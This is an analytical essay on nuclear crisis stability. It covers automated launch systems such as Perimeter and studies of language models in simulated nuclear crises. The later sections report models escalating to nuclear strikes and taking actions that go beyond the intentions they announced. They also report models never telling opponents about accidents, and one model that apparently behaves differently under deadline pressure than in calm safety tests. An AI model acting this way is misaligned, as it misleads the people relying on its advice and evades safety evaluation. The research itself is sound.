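If killing a country's leaders would paralyse its missiles, an enemy has a strong reason to strike first. In the F/S model, the enemy might expect damage of only 20 if it struck first and killed the leaders (F), and 100 if it waited and was struck (S). It would then attack if it thought the chance of being struck was above 20 per cent. If a backup system would still send the missiles their orders, F might rise to 95 and the threshold to 95 per cent. But the backup deters an enemy only if the enemy knows about it, and the Soviet government kept Perimeter secret.

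Perimeter could also restrain Soviet leaders, even if it was kept secret. Korobushin said satellites would detect an attack about 30 minutes before impact, but commanders would not treat it as confirmed until radar picked it up, about 14 minutes before impact. An order took 13 seconds to reach the launch sites. Leaders therefore had more than ten minutes to choose between launching on a warning that might be false and risking death before they could retaliate. With Perimeter, they could switch on the system and wait. Zheleznyakov, whom Wired cited alongside Yarynich, said the point was "to cool down all these hotheads", in a passage quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*. Blair made the same point in ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*.

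As a rough illustration, suppose leaders rate the harm of starting a nuclear war by mistake at 100, and the extra harm of being unable to retaliate after an attack at 20. They would launch on warning if they were more than 83 per cent sure that the alarm was real, since 100/120 is 0.83. If a backup system cut the 20 to 2, they would have to be 98 per cent sure. In the severe crisis used earlier to illustrate false alarms, an alarm had an 85 per cent chance of being right, so leaders would launch if they had no backup but wait if they had one.

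There is little sign that Soviet leaders gained this confidence. Surikov told Hines and colleagues that the basic Soviet posture was pre-emption, because well-informed leaders did not believe their missiles and communications could survive an attack and respond effectively. Burr and Savranskaya report that pre-emption was never official doctrine, and that the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev renounced it in 1980. Even so, Surikov's testimony is a reason to doubt the most reassuring accounts of Perimeter, which come largely from people who worked on it.

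### An American "dead hand"

In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argued that the United States might need an automated system because its leaders had less and less time to respond to an attack. Soviet bombers would have taken hours to arrive. Land-based missiles take about 30 minutes, and submarine-launched missiles take about 15. A hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound, might take six minutes. Stealthy cruise missiles could hit the American command system before anyone detected them.

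Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin considered three other ways out:

- The United States could build forces able to absorb a surprise attack, for example by putting land-based missiles on trucks and trains. It would have to accept many American deaths, the possible loss of its leaders and a radical change to its modernization plans.
- It could strike first when intelligence indicated an imminent attack, which they called antithetical to American values.
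- It could put its own fast missiles close to its adversaries, to frighten them into arms control. This would fail if one nuclear power refused to take part.

Their fourth option was an AI system that would detect an attack, select a response from a list the president had already approved, and direct the forces. They were more cautious about it than their title suggests. They conceded that AI often fails and that a program cannot learn nuclear war through repeated play, as it can learn the board game Go. They also said they were mainly concerned about shrinking decision time, not whether the United States chose this solution.

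Five years later, they took a firmer position in War on the Rocks' *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*. They proposed that each new president work through possible attacks with advisers in peacetime and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would remind the president of that choice during an attack. In automatic mode, it would match the attack to the nearest scenario and authorize the response itself. A president could switch to automatic mode in a crisis and tell the adversary. *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019) had described the original proposal as giving AI control over the launch button, which leaves out the president's part in choosing the responses. But a response chosen in peacetime could be badly wrong for an attack that nobody had imagined.

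Automatic mode would also lack Perimeter's main safeguard. Perimeter is supposed to wait for nuclear explosions, while the American system could respond to weapons still in flight, so a sensor error could be enough to start a war. Lowther and McGiffin would require several differently designed algorithms to agree, with a person stepping in if they did not. Like Shaw and colleagues' voting rule, this gives little protection against a mistake that all the algorithms share.

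The United States also has less need for such a system than Russia does. Its submarines can retaliate hours or days after an attack, so it mainly needs to ensure that someone with authority survives to give the order. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, two former US officials discuss why Russia needs an automated chain of command and the United States doesn't. From the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, some American commanders had authority to retaliate if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Blair described this pre-delegation as a version of the doomsday machine with less gadgetry. Pre-delegation keeps a person in charge of the decision, but it increases the number of people who could start a war without permission.

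### Explosions, earthquakes and secrecy

When the interviewers asked whether an earthquake could set off the trigger, Korobushin replied that the system was not switched on. His answer is reassuring about peacetime but not about a crisis, when the system would be on. RAND researchers described three ways an unintended nuclear war could begin: Dead Hand falsely indicating an attack, a false alarm from early-warning sensors, and the escalation of a conventional war near Russia.

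Requiring both a nuclear explosion and a loss of contact protects against error less than two independent conditions would, because a single event could satisfy both. If each condition had an independent 1 per cent chance of being met falsely during a crisis, both would be met falsely only once in 10,000 crises. But if terrorists set off a nuclear bomb in Moscow, or a Russian warhead exploded there by accident, the sensors would correctly report a nuclear explosion, and communications might well fail at the same moment. The published descriptions of Perimeter do not suggest that its sensors could identify who was responsible.

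A human crew might prevent such a mistake, but it would have little information. In 1983, Stanislav Petrov could telephone headquarters and wait to hear from the radar operators, whereas a Perimeter crew would have to act because nobody was answering. Its members could refuse to launch, but they would probably be reluctant to refuse if they believed their country had just been destroyed.

Nobody could correct the error afterwards, because a ballistic missile cannot be recalled. According to Blair, Perimeter was designed to launch a massive salvo, though the attack that killed the leadership might have been limited. With the leaders dead, there might also be nobody left to accept a ceasefire.

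Secrecy made Perimeter more dangerous. In 1980 a White House strategy document, Presidential Directive 59, encouraged press reports that the United States might target Soviet leaders early in a war. An American president who ordered such an attack to paralyse Soviet forces might have triggered the full retaliation he was trying to prevent. The Independent reported that even in 1993, specialists consulted about Blair's account thought it unlikely but not impossible. The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009) quotes three reasons for the silence from Nicholas Thompson, who wrote the Wired article. The Soviets were habitually secretive, they feared that the United States would find a way to disable the system, and they wanted it to restrain their own leaders, which required no publicity.

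Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) point out in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that Perimeter at least followed fixed rules. They warn that a successor built on machine learning could be harder to understand and therefore more dangerous.

### Would an automated threat be more convincing?

Nuclear threats are hard to believe when the other side can retaliate, because carrying them out would be suicidal. Schelling argued that a government can make a threat credible by giving up some control over what happens next. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws away the steering wheel, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash. An automated launch system could make a nuclear threat credible in the same way, because the prospect of retaliation would not deter a computer unless it was programmed to take that into account.

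In *Out of the Loop*, Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz (2025) tested this idea in three survey experiments in Britain. Their scenario is set in 2030, when Russia under Vladimir Putin invades Estonia, a NATO member. All participants first read an ambiguous version, in which Putin publicly warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia but did not mention nuclear weapons. In the explicit versions, he threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO had used missiles or strike aircraft against those forces. Putin would decide whether to fire in the human-control version, while in the automated version Russian AI would launch as soon as warning systems detected the missiles or aircraft. British and American intelligence confirmed that Putin had given the order and, in the automated version,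 that the system was on.

The first experiment, in September 2023, surveyed 800 members of the public, about half of whom read each explicit version. The second, in February 2024, surveyed about 1,060 people and was a harder test because it left out the statement that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision, and the matching statement in the human-controlled version. The third, in October 2024, gave 117 members of parliament (MPs) both explicit versions in random order, using the second experiment's softer wording.

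In the first experiment, making the threat explicit had a large effect. The share of respondents who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line rose from 35 to 56 per cent, and support for crossing it fell from 54 to 45 per cent. Automating the threat added to the effect. Respondents put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher than under human control, and the risk of an accidental launch about 13 points higher. Twenty per cent strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9 per cent under human control.

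Explicit threats also made the public more hostile to Russia, more willing to raise military spending and less willing to give up British nuclear weapons. These reactions were not significantly stronger when the threat was automated than when it was human-controlled. In the second experiment, the automated threat was again more believable, but its extra effect on willingness to back down was not statistically significant.

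The MPs reacted less strongly, as their average answers show.

| Question to MPs | Ambiguous threat | Nuclear threat, human control | Nuclear threat, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Russia uses a nuclear weapon if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to crossing the line, on a seven-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of accidental nuclear use | Not asked | 26.3% | 28.2% |

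MPs were more opposed to crossing the line when the threat was automated than when a human controlled it, and this was the only statistically significant difference between the two. Support for crossing was about 9 percentage points lower, or roughly ten of the 117 members. The MPs' estimates of how likely Russia was to fire were not significantly higher. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or may have found it easier to justify backing down to voters. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not test them. In their 2026 article, they write that automation made Russian threats "more credible" and respondents more willing to back down. The MPs' answers support only the second claim when automated threats are compared with threats that Putin controlled.

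### From a survey to a crisis

The experiments measure how people in a threatened country answer questions about an invented war, not whether a Russian leader would hand a launch decision to a computer. MPs do not command British forces, and a prime minister would have secret intelligence, allied governments to consult and perhaps a line to Moscow. Each MP also read both explicit versions, which may have drawn attention to how they differed, though Schwartz and Horowitz cite research suggesting that this usually has little effect on results.

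The scenario also removes what would probably be the biggest doubt in practice, whether the leader still had the power to stop the system. A leader could announce an automated system while secretly keeping that power, which would frighten opponents at much less risk. Opponents would know this, and would find it very hard to check whether the software worked as he said. Schwartz and Horowitz accept that this uncertainty could weaken the threat, and leave it for future research.

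A truly automated system would be very risky for the country making the threat. If NATO had a 50 per cent chance of intervening despite a human-controlled threat, and Putin then used a nuclear weapon 2 per cent of the time, the overall chance of nuclear use would be 1 per cent. If automation reduced the chance of intervention by 9 percentage points, as it reduced support among MPs, but the computer always fired when NATO intervened, the chance of nuclear use would be 41 per cent. Automation would have to cut the chance of intervention to 1 per cent to avoid raising the overall risk. These figures exclude false detections, and strike aircraft are easier to confuse with something harmless than nuclear explosions are.

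A leader who was desperate or underestimated these risks might still be tempted. A revisionist state, one that wants to change borders or other existing arrangements, could seize territory quickly and use an automated threat to deter others from retaking it. Schwartz and Horowitz think the temptation would be greatest for a country that was losing a conventional war, feared a very fast defeat or expected a strike on its leaders, but they consider most leaders unlikely to make such a threat. The Soviet case supports this view, since the government would have had to announce Perimeter to use it for blackmail and did not.

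A system like Perimeter can strengthen strategic stability in the narrow sense when a country's leaders are easy to kill and might otherwise launch on warning, provided that the system waits for nuclear explosions and leaves the last step to people. A system that fires on warning loses most of that benefit. Automation is harder to justify in the broader sense of stability, which depends on rivals restraining themselves. The same machinery can protect a country's ability to retaliate or its conquests, depending on what triggers it. A government could change the trigger from a nuclear explosion on its own soil to the take-off of foreign aircraft, and its rivals might have to rely on its word about which trigger was in use.

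Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that threatened governments could weaken such blackmail by declaring in advance that they will not back down. This might deter a leader who has not yet switched the system on. If he already has, and it really is automatic, only the threatened governments could still stop the war, and their declaration would make it harder for them to back down.

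## How language models behave in simulated nuclear crises

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Language models could affect a nuclear crisis without controlling any weapons, by advising planners, drafting options for leaders or playing the enemy in an exercise. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) reports that AI has so far been used in such exercises mainly to analyse data and support decisions. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which the US command in Europe gives a model data on Russian troop movements and asks it how to deter an attack.

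A model that often recommends nuclear threats could present leaders with that option more often. A model that plays every enemy as reckless could teach officers to expect a nuclear attack, which would raise p in the F/S model. Nobody has shown that either has happened, but both depend on how models behave in a crisis, which researchers can test.

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models run eight imaginary countries through a 14-day crisis. The models tended to escalate suddenly and unpredictably, in rare cases as far as nuclear war. The same year Max Lamparth and colleagues gave models and national-security experts a simulated US-Chinese crisis with no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and small changes to the scenario shifted the models' answers (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, 2026).

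### A tournament of 21 crises

Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a much longer simulation, published in February 2026 as *AI Arms and Influence*. He set OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash against each other in pairs, as leaders of two nuclear powers. Each pair played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

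The two countries loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had 1,944 warheads and 16 army divisions, and the other had 347 warheads and 140 divisions. The crises ranged from a border dispute, with nervous allies watching, to intelligence that the enemy was about to launch.

On each turn, a model chose from 30 options. Payne adapted them from the "escalation ladder" of Herman Kahn, an American strategist who in 1965 described 44 steps from a diplomatic quarrel to all-out nuclear war. Payne assigned each option a score but gave the models only the descriptions.

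| Score | Options |
|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | Eight concessions, from complete surrender to a symbolic gesture |
| 0 | Return all forces to their positions before the crisis |
| 3 to 100 | Eleven diplomatic, economic and conventional military actions |
| 125 to 350 | Nuclear alerts, deployments, a demonstration explosion, a nuclear threat |
| 450 to 725 | Nuclear strikes on military targets |
| 850 and 950 | Threats of all-out nuclear attack |
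| 1000 | Nuclear attack on the capital and population centres |

Before acting, each model wrote an assessment of the situation and a forecast of its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention, which Payne calls a signal, and separately chose an action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides' actions took effect at the same time. GPT-5.2's actions roughly matched its signals 75 per cent of the time, Claude's 72 per cent and Gemini's 50 per cent. Claude's low-level actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time, but 70 per cent of its actions between 200 and 500 on the scale went further than it had announced.

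The game also included accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the program would replace it with an action one to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident knew about it. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games, and no model ever told its opponent that one had occurred, although Payne's instructions raised the possibility. The opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. This matters for crisis stability because a government that hears no explanation for a frightening move will probably assume the worst. Hotlines would be less useful to a government whose adviser never suggested sending an explanation.

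### How often did the models use nuclear weapons?

At least one side made nuclear signals in all 21 games. In 20 of them, at least one side took an action scored at 450 or above, which Payne counts as tactical nuclear use. The models differed in how far they escalated.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games in which it reached 450 or above | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Games in which it reached 850 or above | 64% | 29% | 36% |
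| Games in which it reached 1000 | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

The count of nuclear use may be slightly too high, because the options at 850 and 950 are only threats. A model that threatened cities without firing anything would still count as having used a nuclear weapon. But Payne mentions only three such threats made before either side had used a nuclear weapon, so at least 17 of the 21 games probably included nuclear strikes.

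King's College London's summary, *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, says that crossing the tactical threshold was "less common" than signalling, while Payne calls nuclear escalation "near-universal". Both descriptions are defensible, because nuclear use was rare on any given turn but happened at some point in nearly every game. The models made about 650 choices in all, and only 28 of 450 or above came before the last turn of a game. Even if both sides had chosen 450 or above on the last turn of every game, the total would be 70, or about 11 per cent of all choices.

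All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a game with intelligence reports that the enemy was about to strike. GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, after choosing 725 in one game and 950 in the other. Claude never went above 850, the threat to attack cities.

### Did no model ever back down?

Payne's abstract says that no model ever chose "accommodation or withdrawal", and Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reported that eight de-escalation options went unused in all 21 games. The Axios report is correct, but the abstract's claim is too strong. The models chose the option scored at zero 45 times, about 7 per cent of their choices, and that option returns all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which most people would call a withdrawal.

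In one game, the scenario warned of an imminent nuclear attack, and Claude explained its opening move by saying that acting on doubtful intelligence could cause the war it was trying to prevent. Claude went on to win. When GPT-5.2 played against itself, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns, though one was slowly losing territory.

No model ever proposed a ceasefire, one of the eight unused options. The rules help explain this. On each turn, the side with the higher-scoring action gained territory, and it gained more when the gap was wider. The game also could not end in a compromise accepted by both sides. A model that offered a ceasefire would have lost territory and received nothing in return, so its failure to offer one is weak evidence of what it would advise a government that could negotiate.

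Threats did not work well either. After a nuclear-level action, the other side de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time. After actions of 450 or above, the figure was 18 per cent according to the main text and 14 per cent according to an appendix. If human leaders reacted the same way, limited nuclear strikes meant to frighten an enemy into retreat would usually make a crisis worse. But this result comes from the same scoring system, which penalised retreat.

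### What changed with a deadline?

Nine games had no deadline apart from a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and if neither side had won outright by then, the side with more territory won. Claude and Gemini escalated about as much with a deadline as without one, but GPT-5.2 escalated far more with one. It reached 450 or above in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight with one.

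Payne suspects that training taught GPT-5.2 to avoid escalation, but that the prospect of certain defeat could override that training. He accepts that he cannot prove this from outside OpenAI. If he is right, a model could pass safety tests in calm conditions but give very different advice when time is short.

The evidence for this is mixed. With so few games, a difference in GPT-5.2's win rate as large as the one Payne found would arise by chance about 6 per cent of the time. The rise in nuclear use is much harder to attribute to chance. But the games with deadlines also had different storylines from those without. In one scenario, the models were told that success "requires decisive nuclear action", and in another that all options must be considered when the alternative is national annihilation. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the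 story. He reports that GPT-5.2 held back in earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario when nothing enforced the deadline. This supports his explanation, but he gives few details.

A competition for mining rights is a cleaner example, since nothing in the scenario recommends using nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn, chose a limited nuclear strike and won. But a nuclear strike was safest on that turn, because the game ended before the other side could respond. Real governments never get a last turn like this. They can face something like a deadline if they expect to lose their missile launchers within hours, but they must still expect retaliation.

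### A benchmark with 151 scenarios

Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, asked eight models single multiple-choice questions about what a particular country should do, instead of having them play long games. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, which the researchers turned into 9,514 prompts by changing the country and adding sentences that raised the pressure. They put each prompt to every model five times, with the answers in random order, and collected about 380,000 responses.

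The questions have no correct answers. The benchmark reports how often a model chose each option, averaged so that every scenario counts equally.

| Subject | Scenarios | Options | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation in a crisis | 76 | No escalation; threat or use of conventional force; threat or use of nuclear force | Nuclear threat or use in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model; use alone in under 2% |
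| Arms control | 25 | Cooperate or not | Refusal to cooperate in 41% to 72% of answers |
| Stopping another country's nuclear programme | 25 | No, middle or high intervention | Most answers chose the middle option |
| Building nuclear weapons | 25 | Yes or no | "No" in at least 99% of answers |

In escalation scenarios, two Chinese models were at opposite extremes, with ERNIE choosing nuclear options least often and GLM most often. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose nuclear use. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose it most often, at 1.9 per cent, but also chose not to escalate more often than any other model. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis but refused arms-control agreements more often than five of the other seven models. That result may partly reflect the answers available. When the researchers added "None of the above" in a small follow-up, the models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control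 responses, each time proposing cooperation with conditions.

The same model often gave different answers to the same question. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and for 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. On average, the models chose nuclear options 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. This difference need not be bias, since some countries do plan to threaten nuclear use earlier than others. Adding sentences about a threat to national survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised the rate of nuclear recommendations by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but had no significant effect on the other five models.

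In one scenario that bears directly on crisis stability, an enemy's conventional attacks have destroyed half of a country's nuclear arsenal, and the model has to recommend a response. In the paper's printed example, Gemini advised the United States to threaten China with nuclear weapons but rejected a first strike. Comparing such scenarios with those in which the arsenal is safe would show whether the danger of losing it makes nuclear advice more likely, but the headline rates combine all 76 scenarios.

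### The same model in three experiments

In both the benchmark and Payne's games, models recommend nuclear threats fairly readily. The results seem to conflict on nuclear use, which appears in under 2 per cent of the benchmark's answers but in nearly all of Payne's games. Part of the difference arises because each game includes many choices. If each choice carried a 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, a game with two players and 16 turns would have a 48 per cent chance of including at least one use, which is still only about half the rate Payne found.

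A third experiment shows more clearly how much the set-up matters. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a country on the last move of a game. Only that country had nuclear weapons, nobody could retaliate and a launch guaranteed victory. Touchent did not mention civilians in the instructions and told the models that the leadership expected to win. All three studies included GPT-5.2.

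| Experiment | GPT-5.2's situation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Long crisis, no deadline | 450 or above in 17% of games |
| Payne | Long crisis with a deadline | 450 or above in 100% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | One decision, five options | Nuclear use in under 0.01% of answers; nuclear threat in 15% |
| Touchent | One decision, no possible retaliation | Launch in 93% to 100% of answers, depending on the scenario and language |

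GPT-5.2's answers depended heavily on the question, so no single row shows that it is cautious or aggressive in general.

Tiny changes to a prompt can affect how often a model launches. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning Touchent's game, it launched 40 per cent of the time. Adding an instruction to write out its analysis in English raised this to 93 per cent, but changing "English" to "Japanese" in that instruction lowered it to 37 per cent. Five of the nine models launched in most cases whatever the language. These results describe how models respond to prompts and have no direct bearing on crisis stability, because the enemy in the game has no nuclear weapons and so there is no first strike to fear.

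### From the game to a real crisis

Retaliation is also weak in Payne's game. A side that launches an all-out attack can gain enough territory to win at once, unless its opponent happens to launch on the same turn. The score counts territory but not deaths. In the F/S model, this makes F, the damage a side suffers if it strikes first, close to zero however well the enemy has hidden its missiles. The central claim of crisis stability theory is that secure forces discourage a first strike, and the game therefore cannot show whether they would restrain a language model. Payne could test this by giving the victim of an all-out attack one more turn to retaliate and subtracting the resulting damage from the attacker's score.

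An abstract score may also affect the advice. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study of how models choose military targets, notes that a simulation's level of abstraction can influence how much moral judgement it involves. A model given the score "territory +2.28" may be less likely to mention burned cities than one given a casualty estimate.

None of the three experiments compares models with people facing the same choices. Payne contrasts his results with the absence of nuclear use since 1945, but human players might also fire nuclear weapons in a game where nobody dies. Comparing models with people is feasible. The Effective Altruism Forum post *AI nuclear integration* describes an experiment that gave 113 people and two older models the same five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) warns that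 language models are not human decision-makers and cannot replace historical research or experiments with people.

The results may also reflect the models' training data. Payne points out that models learn from Cold War writing that treats battlefield nuclear weapons as usable. They probably also learn from novels and film scripts, in which a crisis usually gets worse before the story ends. His prompts described one leader as young and image-conscious and the other as dramatic and unpredictable, which may have led the models to continue a familiar story. He had each model play both leaders, and the differences between models remained, so the roles alone did not determine the outcome. But every game used the same Cold War setting, so this check cannot rule out an effect common to all three models. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about the atomic bombings explains why some models are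 more restrained in Japanese. This is plausible but hard to confirm, because outsiders cannot inspect the training data and no model mentioned Hiroshima or Nagasaki.

The models in these studies also go out of date quickly. Payne's version of Claude dated from May 2025, nine months before his paper, and all three companies have since released newer models, so his exact percentages are a poor guide to current models. The models' sensitivity to wording is probably more lasting, since Lamparth and colleagues found it in 2024 and two 2026 studies, one by Touchent and one by Jensen and colleagues, found it again.

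### Does it matter if people still decide?

A sceptic can accept all these results and still think that people are the real source of danger. People took nuclear risks before language models existed. Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba, and Thomas Schelling recommended nuclear threats in a 1961 memo to President Kennedy. A president could also ignore a reckless suggestion from a language model, perhaps more easily than one from a general.

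Leaders usually choose from options that someone else has prepared. Jensen and colleagues note that military planners develop several courses of action for a decision-maker to compare. If a model writes the first draft, its tendencies can affect which options reach the leader, and a nuclear threat may look more normal because it is on the list. Automation bias could keep staff from questioning the draft. Many offices may also use the same model, so several staffs could appear to agree independently when they are repeating the same output.

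Inconsistent answers give people another way to misuse a model. DeepSeek answered each escalation prompt five times, and for 42 per cent of the prompts its answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear recommendations. An official who already wanted to threaten nuclear war could often get a model to agree by asking again, then show colleagues only the answer that suited him. The danger would begin with the official, but the model's answer would make his case look more objective.

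Nobody knows how strong these effects would be in a nuclear crisis, because the three experiments measure what models recommend, not how officials respond. Jensen and colleagues call for research on whether models change human decisions in more realistic settings. A useful test would put teams of experienced planners, some with a model and some without, through the same simulated crisis, in which each side has survivable forces, and compare how soon the teams raised the alert or considered striking first.

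## Threats to sabotage a rival's AI programme

A government could see a rival's AI programme as a threat and attack the rival's data centres to stop it. Such an attack would damage strategic stability in the broad sense, in which nuclear powers restrain themselves and do not fight each other. It would threaten stability in the narrow sense if the fighting escalated, or if leaders attacked because they expected the rival's AI to expose their nuclear forces to a first strike.

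### Why attack a rival that isn't about to attack?

A preventive attack, unlike a pre-emptive one, is meant to stop a future shift in power, even if the rival has no plans for war today. The rival can promise not to abuse its future strength, but nobody will be able to enforce that promise once it is strong. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) apply this to superintelligence in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They think Russia, for example, would not be reassured by an American promise to use it only for peaceful purposes. Delaney considers a partial remedy in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, in which the United States would train its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any successor without the same rule. He doubts that the United States would accept such a tight constraint.

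Leaders might also feel they had little time. Once AI can do AI research without people, each generation of AI could design a better successor, and a small lead might become decisive. Hendrycks and Khoja call this an intelligence recursion.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that leaders count domination by a rival as a loss of 100 and see a 30 per cent chance that the rival's AI project will lead to it. A cyberattack with a 50 per cent chance of stopping the project would prevent an expected loss of 15 (100 × 0.3 × 0.5). The expected loss from retaliation is 5, so the attack looks worthwhile. Missile strikes with an 80 per cent chance of success would prevent an expected loss of 24, but they also carry a 20 per cent chance of a nuclear war, which the leaders count as a loss of 200. The expected loss from war is therefore 40, and the leaders don't order the strikes. If new intelligence raises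 their estimate of the chance of domination to 90 per cent, the strikes would prevent an expected loss of 72, which gives leaders who have already tried cyberattacks without success a reason to order the strikes.

The main difference from the F/S model is that neither side in this example expects the other to attack. Secure nuclear forces still help, because they make a war more damaging for whoever starts it. But they do not reduce fear based on a forecast of a rival's future power.

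### The case for MAIM

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, named this situation mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). They argued that states were already approaching a balance in which each could sabotage the other's bid for dominance, and that governments should try to stabilise it. Their argument has five steps.

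1. **States will fear domination.** A country with sole control of superintelligence could develop new weapons faster than anyone could respond. If it lost control of the AI, its rivals would be in danger as well, so they have reason to stop a project whether they expect it to succeed or fail. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the three authors imagined Beijing overtaking American laboratories and nearing AI that could improve itself, and asked how Washington might reasonably respond.
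2. **Rivals can see the projects.** Training the best models takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that developers cannot easily put them underground. Hendrycks and Khoja add that most laboratories have lax security, so a capable intelligence service can learn a great deal about their work.
3. **Sabotage is feasible.** The same weaknesses let attackers in, and powerful states could cut off supplies of the best chips for months or years.
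4. **States can escalate gradually.** Delaney's version of the ladder starts with cyberattacks on training runs. It continues through deniable sabotage, such as paying criminals to cut fibre-optic cables, to assassinations of researchers and conventional missile strikes. The top two rungs are nuclear strikes on AI facilities and nuclear explosions high above the country to destroy its electronics.
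5. **The threat produces restraint.** A government that expects sabotage will not try for a monopoly, and may prefer a slower pace that both sides can check.

The name deliberately recalls mutual assured destruction, but the two work differently.

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What sets off the response | A nuclear attack | A project that seems close to giving a rival dominance |
| When the response comes | After the attack | Before the project crosses the threshold |
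| What has to be secure or exposed | Each side's retaliatory forces must be secure | Each side's AI projects must stay exposed to sabotage |
| What the offender loses | Its cities | Its AI project, or some months or years of progress |
| How long it has to last | Indefinitely | Some years, until states can set up a system with better verification |

Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, rejects the comparison between MAIM and MAD in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that MAD kept the peace because neither side could gain from striking first, whereas MAIM would make striking first the normal way to enforce the rules. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the parallel was only a teaching aid, and that American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme are a closer one. The Iranian case shows that a state will sabotage a technology it fears, but it is a poor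 guide to relations between the United States and China because Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

### Where is the line?

A nuclear attack is hard to mistake for anything else. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, written with Delaney, Wildeford counts this clear red line among the things that make MAD work. AI development has no obvious equivalent. Delaney points out that a country could expand its computing power and training runs gradually, so that no single step seemed to justify an attack. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis finds that the MAIM proposal does not meet the usual conditions for deterrence, which include a clearly communicated red line.

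Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the line is intelligence recursion, and they deny that deterrence needs precise lines. American generals have said that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has tested the threat by taking down the power grid. But everyone would notice if the grid went down, while a foreign intelligence service would find it much harder to tell whether people still direct a laboratory's research or only approve what the AI proposes.

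Timing makes this worse. Abecassis warned that a recursion could finish in days or weeks, too fast for anyone to intervene. Hendrycks and Khoja say it would take months to years according to most projections, and that if these are wrong, states could agree to draw the line earlier, with a wider margin. That is sensible, but an earlier line would forbid work that is less obviously dangerous, so it would be harder to justify going to war to enforce it.

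### Could sabotage stop a determined rival?

Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller doubted that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. AI training could also continue in hardened sites or across many linked data centres.

This objection is weaker than it looks, because an attacker doesn't need to destroy all of a rival's computing power. A first strike that destroys 80 per cent of an enemy's missiles is a catastrophic failure, but destroying 80 per cent of its computing power might be enough. If the pace of research were proportional to computing power, a year's work would then take five years. Delaney counts a delay of only six months as a success. However, the most dangerous project might still be running on the remaining 20 per cent.

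Rehman and colleagues argued that a government that gives up its project loses the same thing as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well carry on. Suppose dominance is worth 10 and the project costs 1. Even with an 80 per cent chance of sabotage, carrying on is worth 1 on average (0.2 × 10 − 1), and stopping is worth nothing. Stopping becomes the better choice only if sabotage would succeed more than 90 per cent of the time or the rival offers something in return. Delaney expects that a China worried enough to sabotage American projects would also be willing to limit its own. If Washington valued those limits at 3, stopping would be worth more than the 1 it could expect from carrying on.

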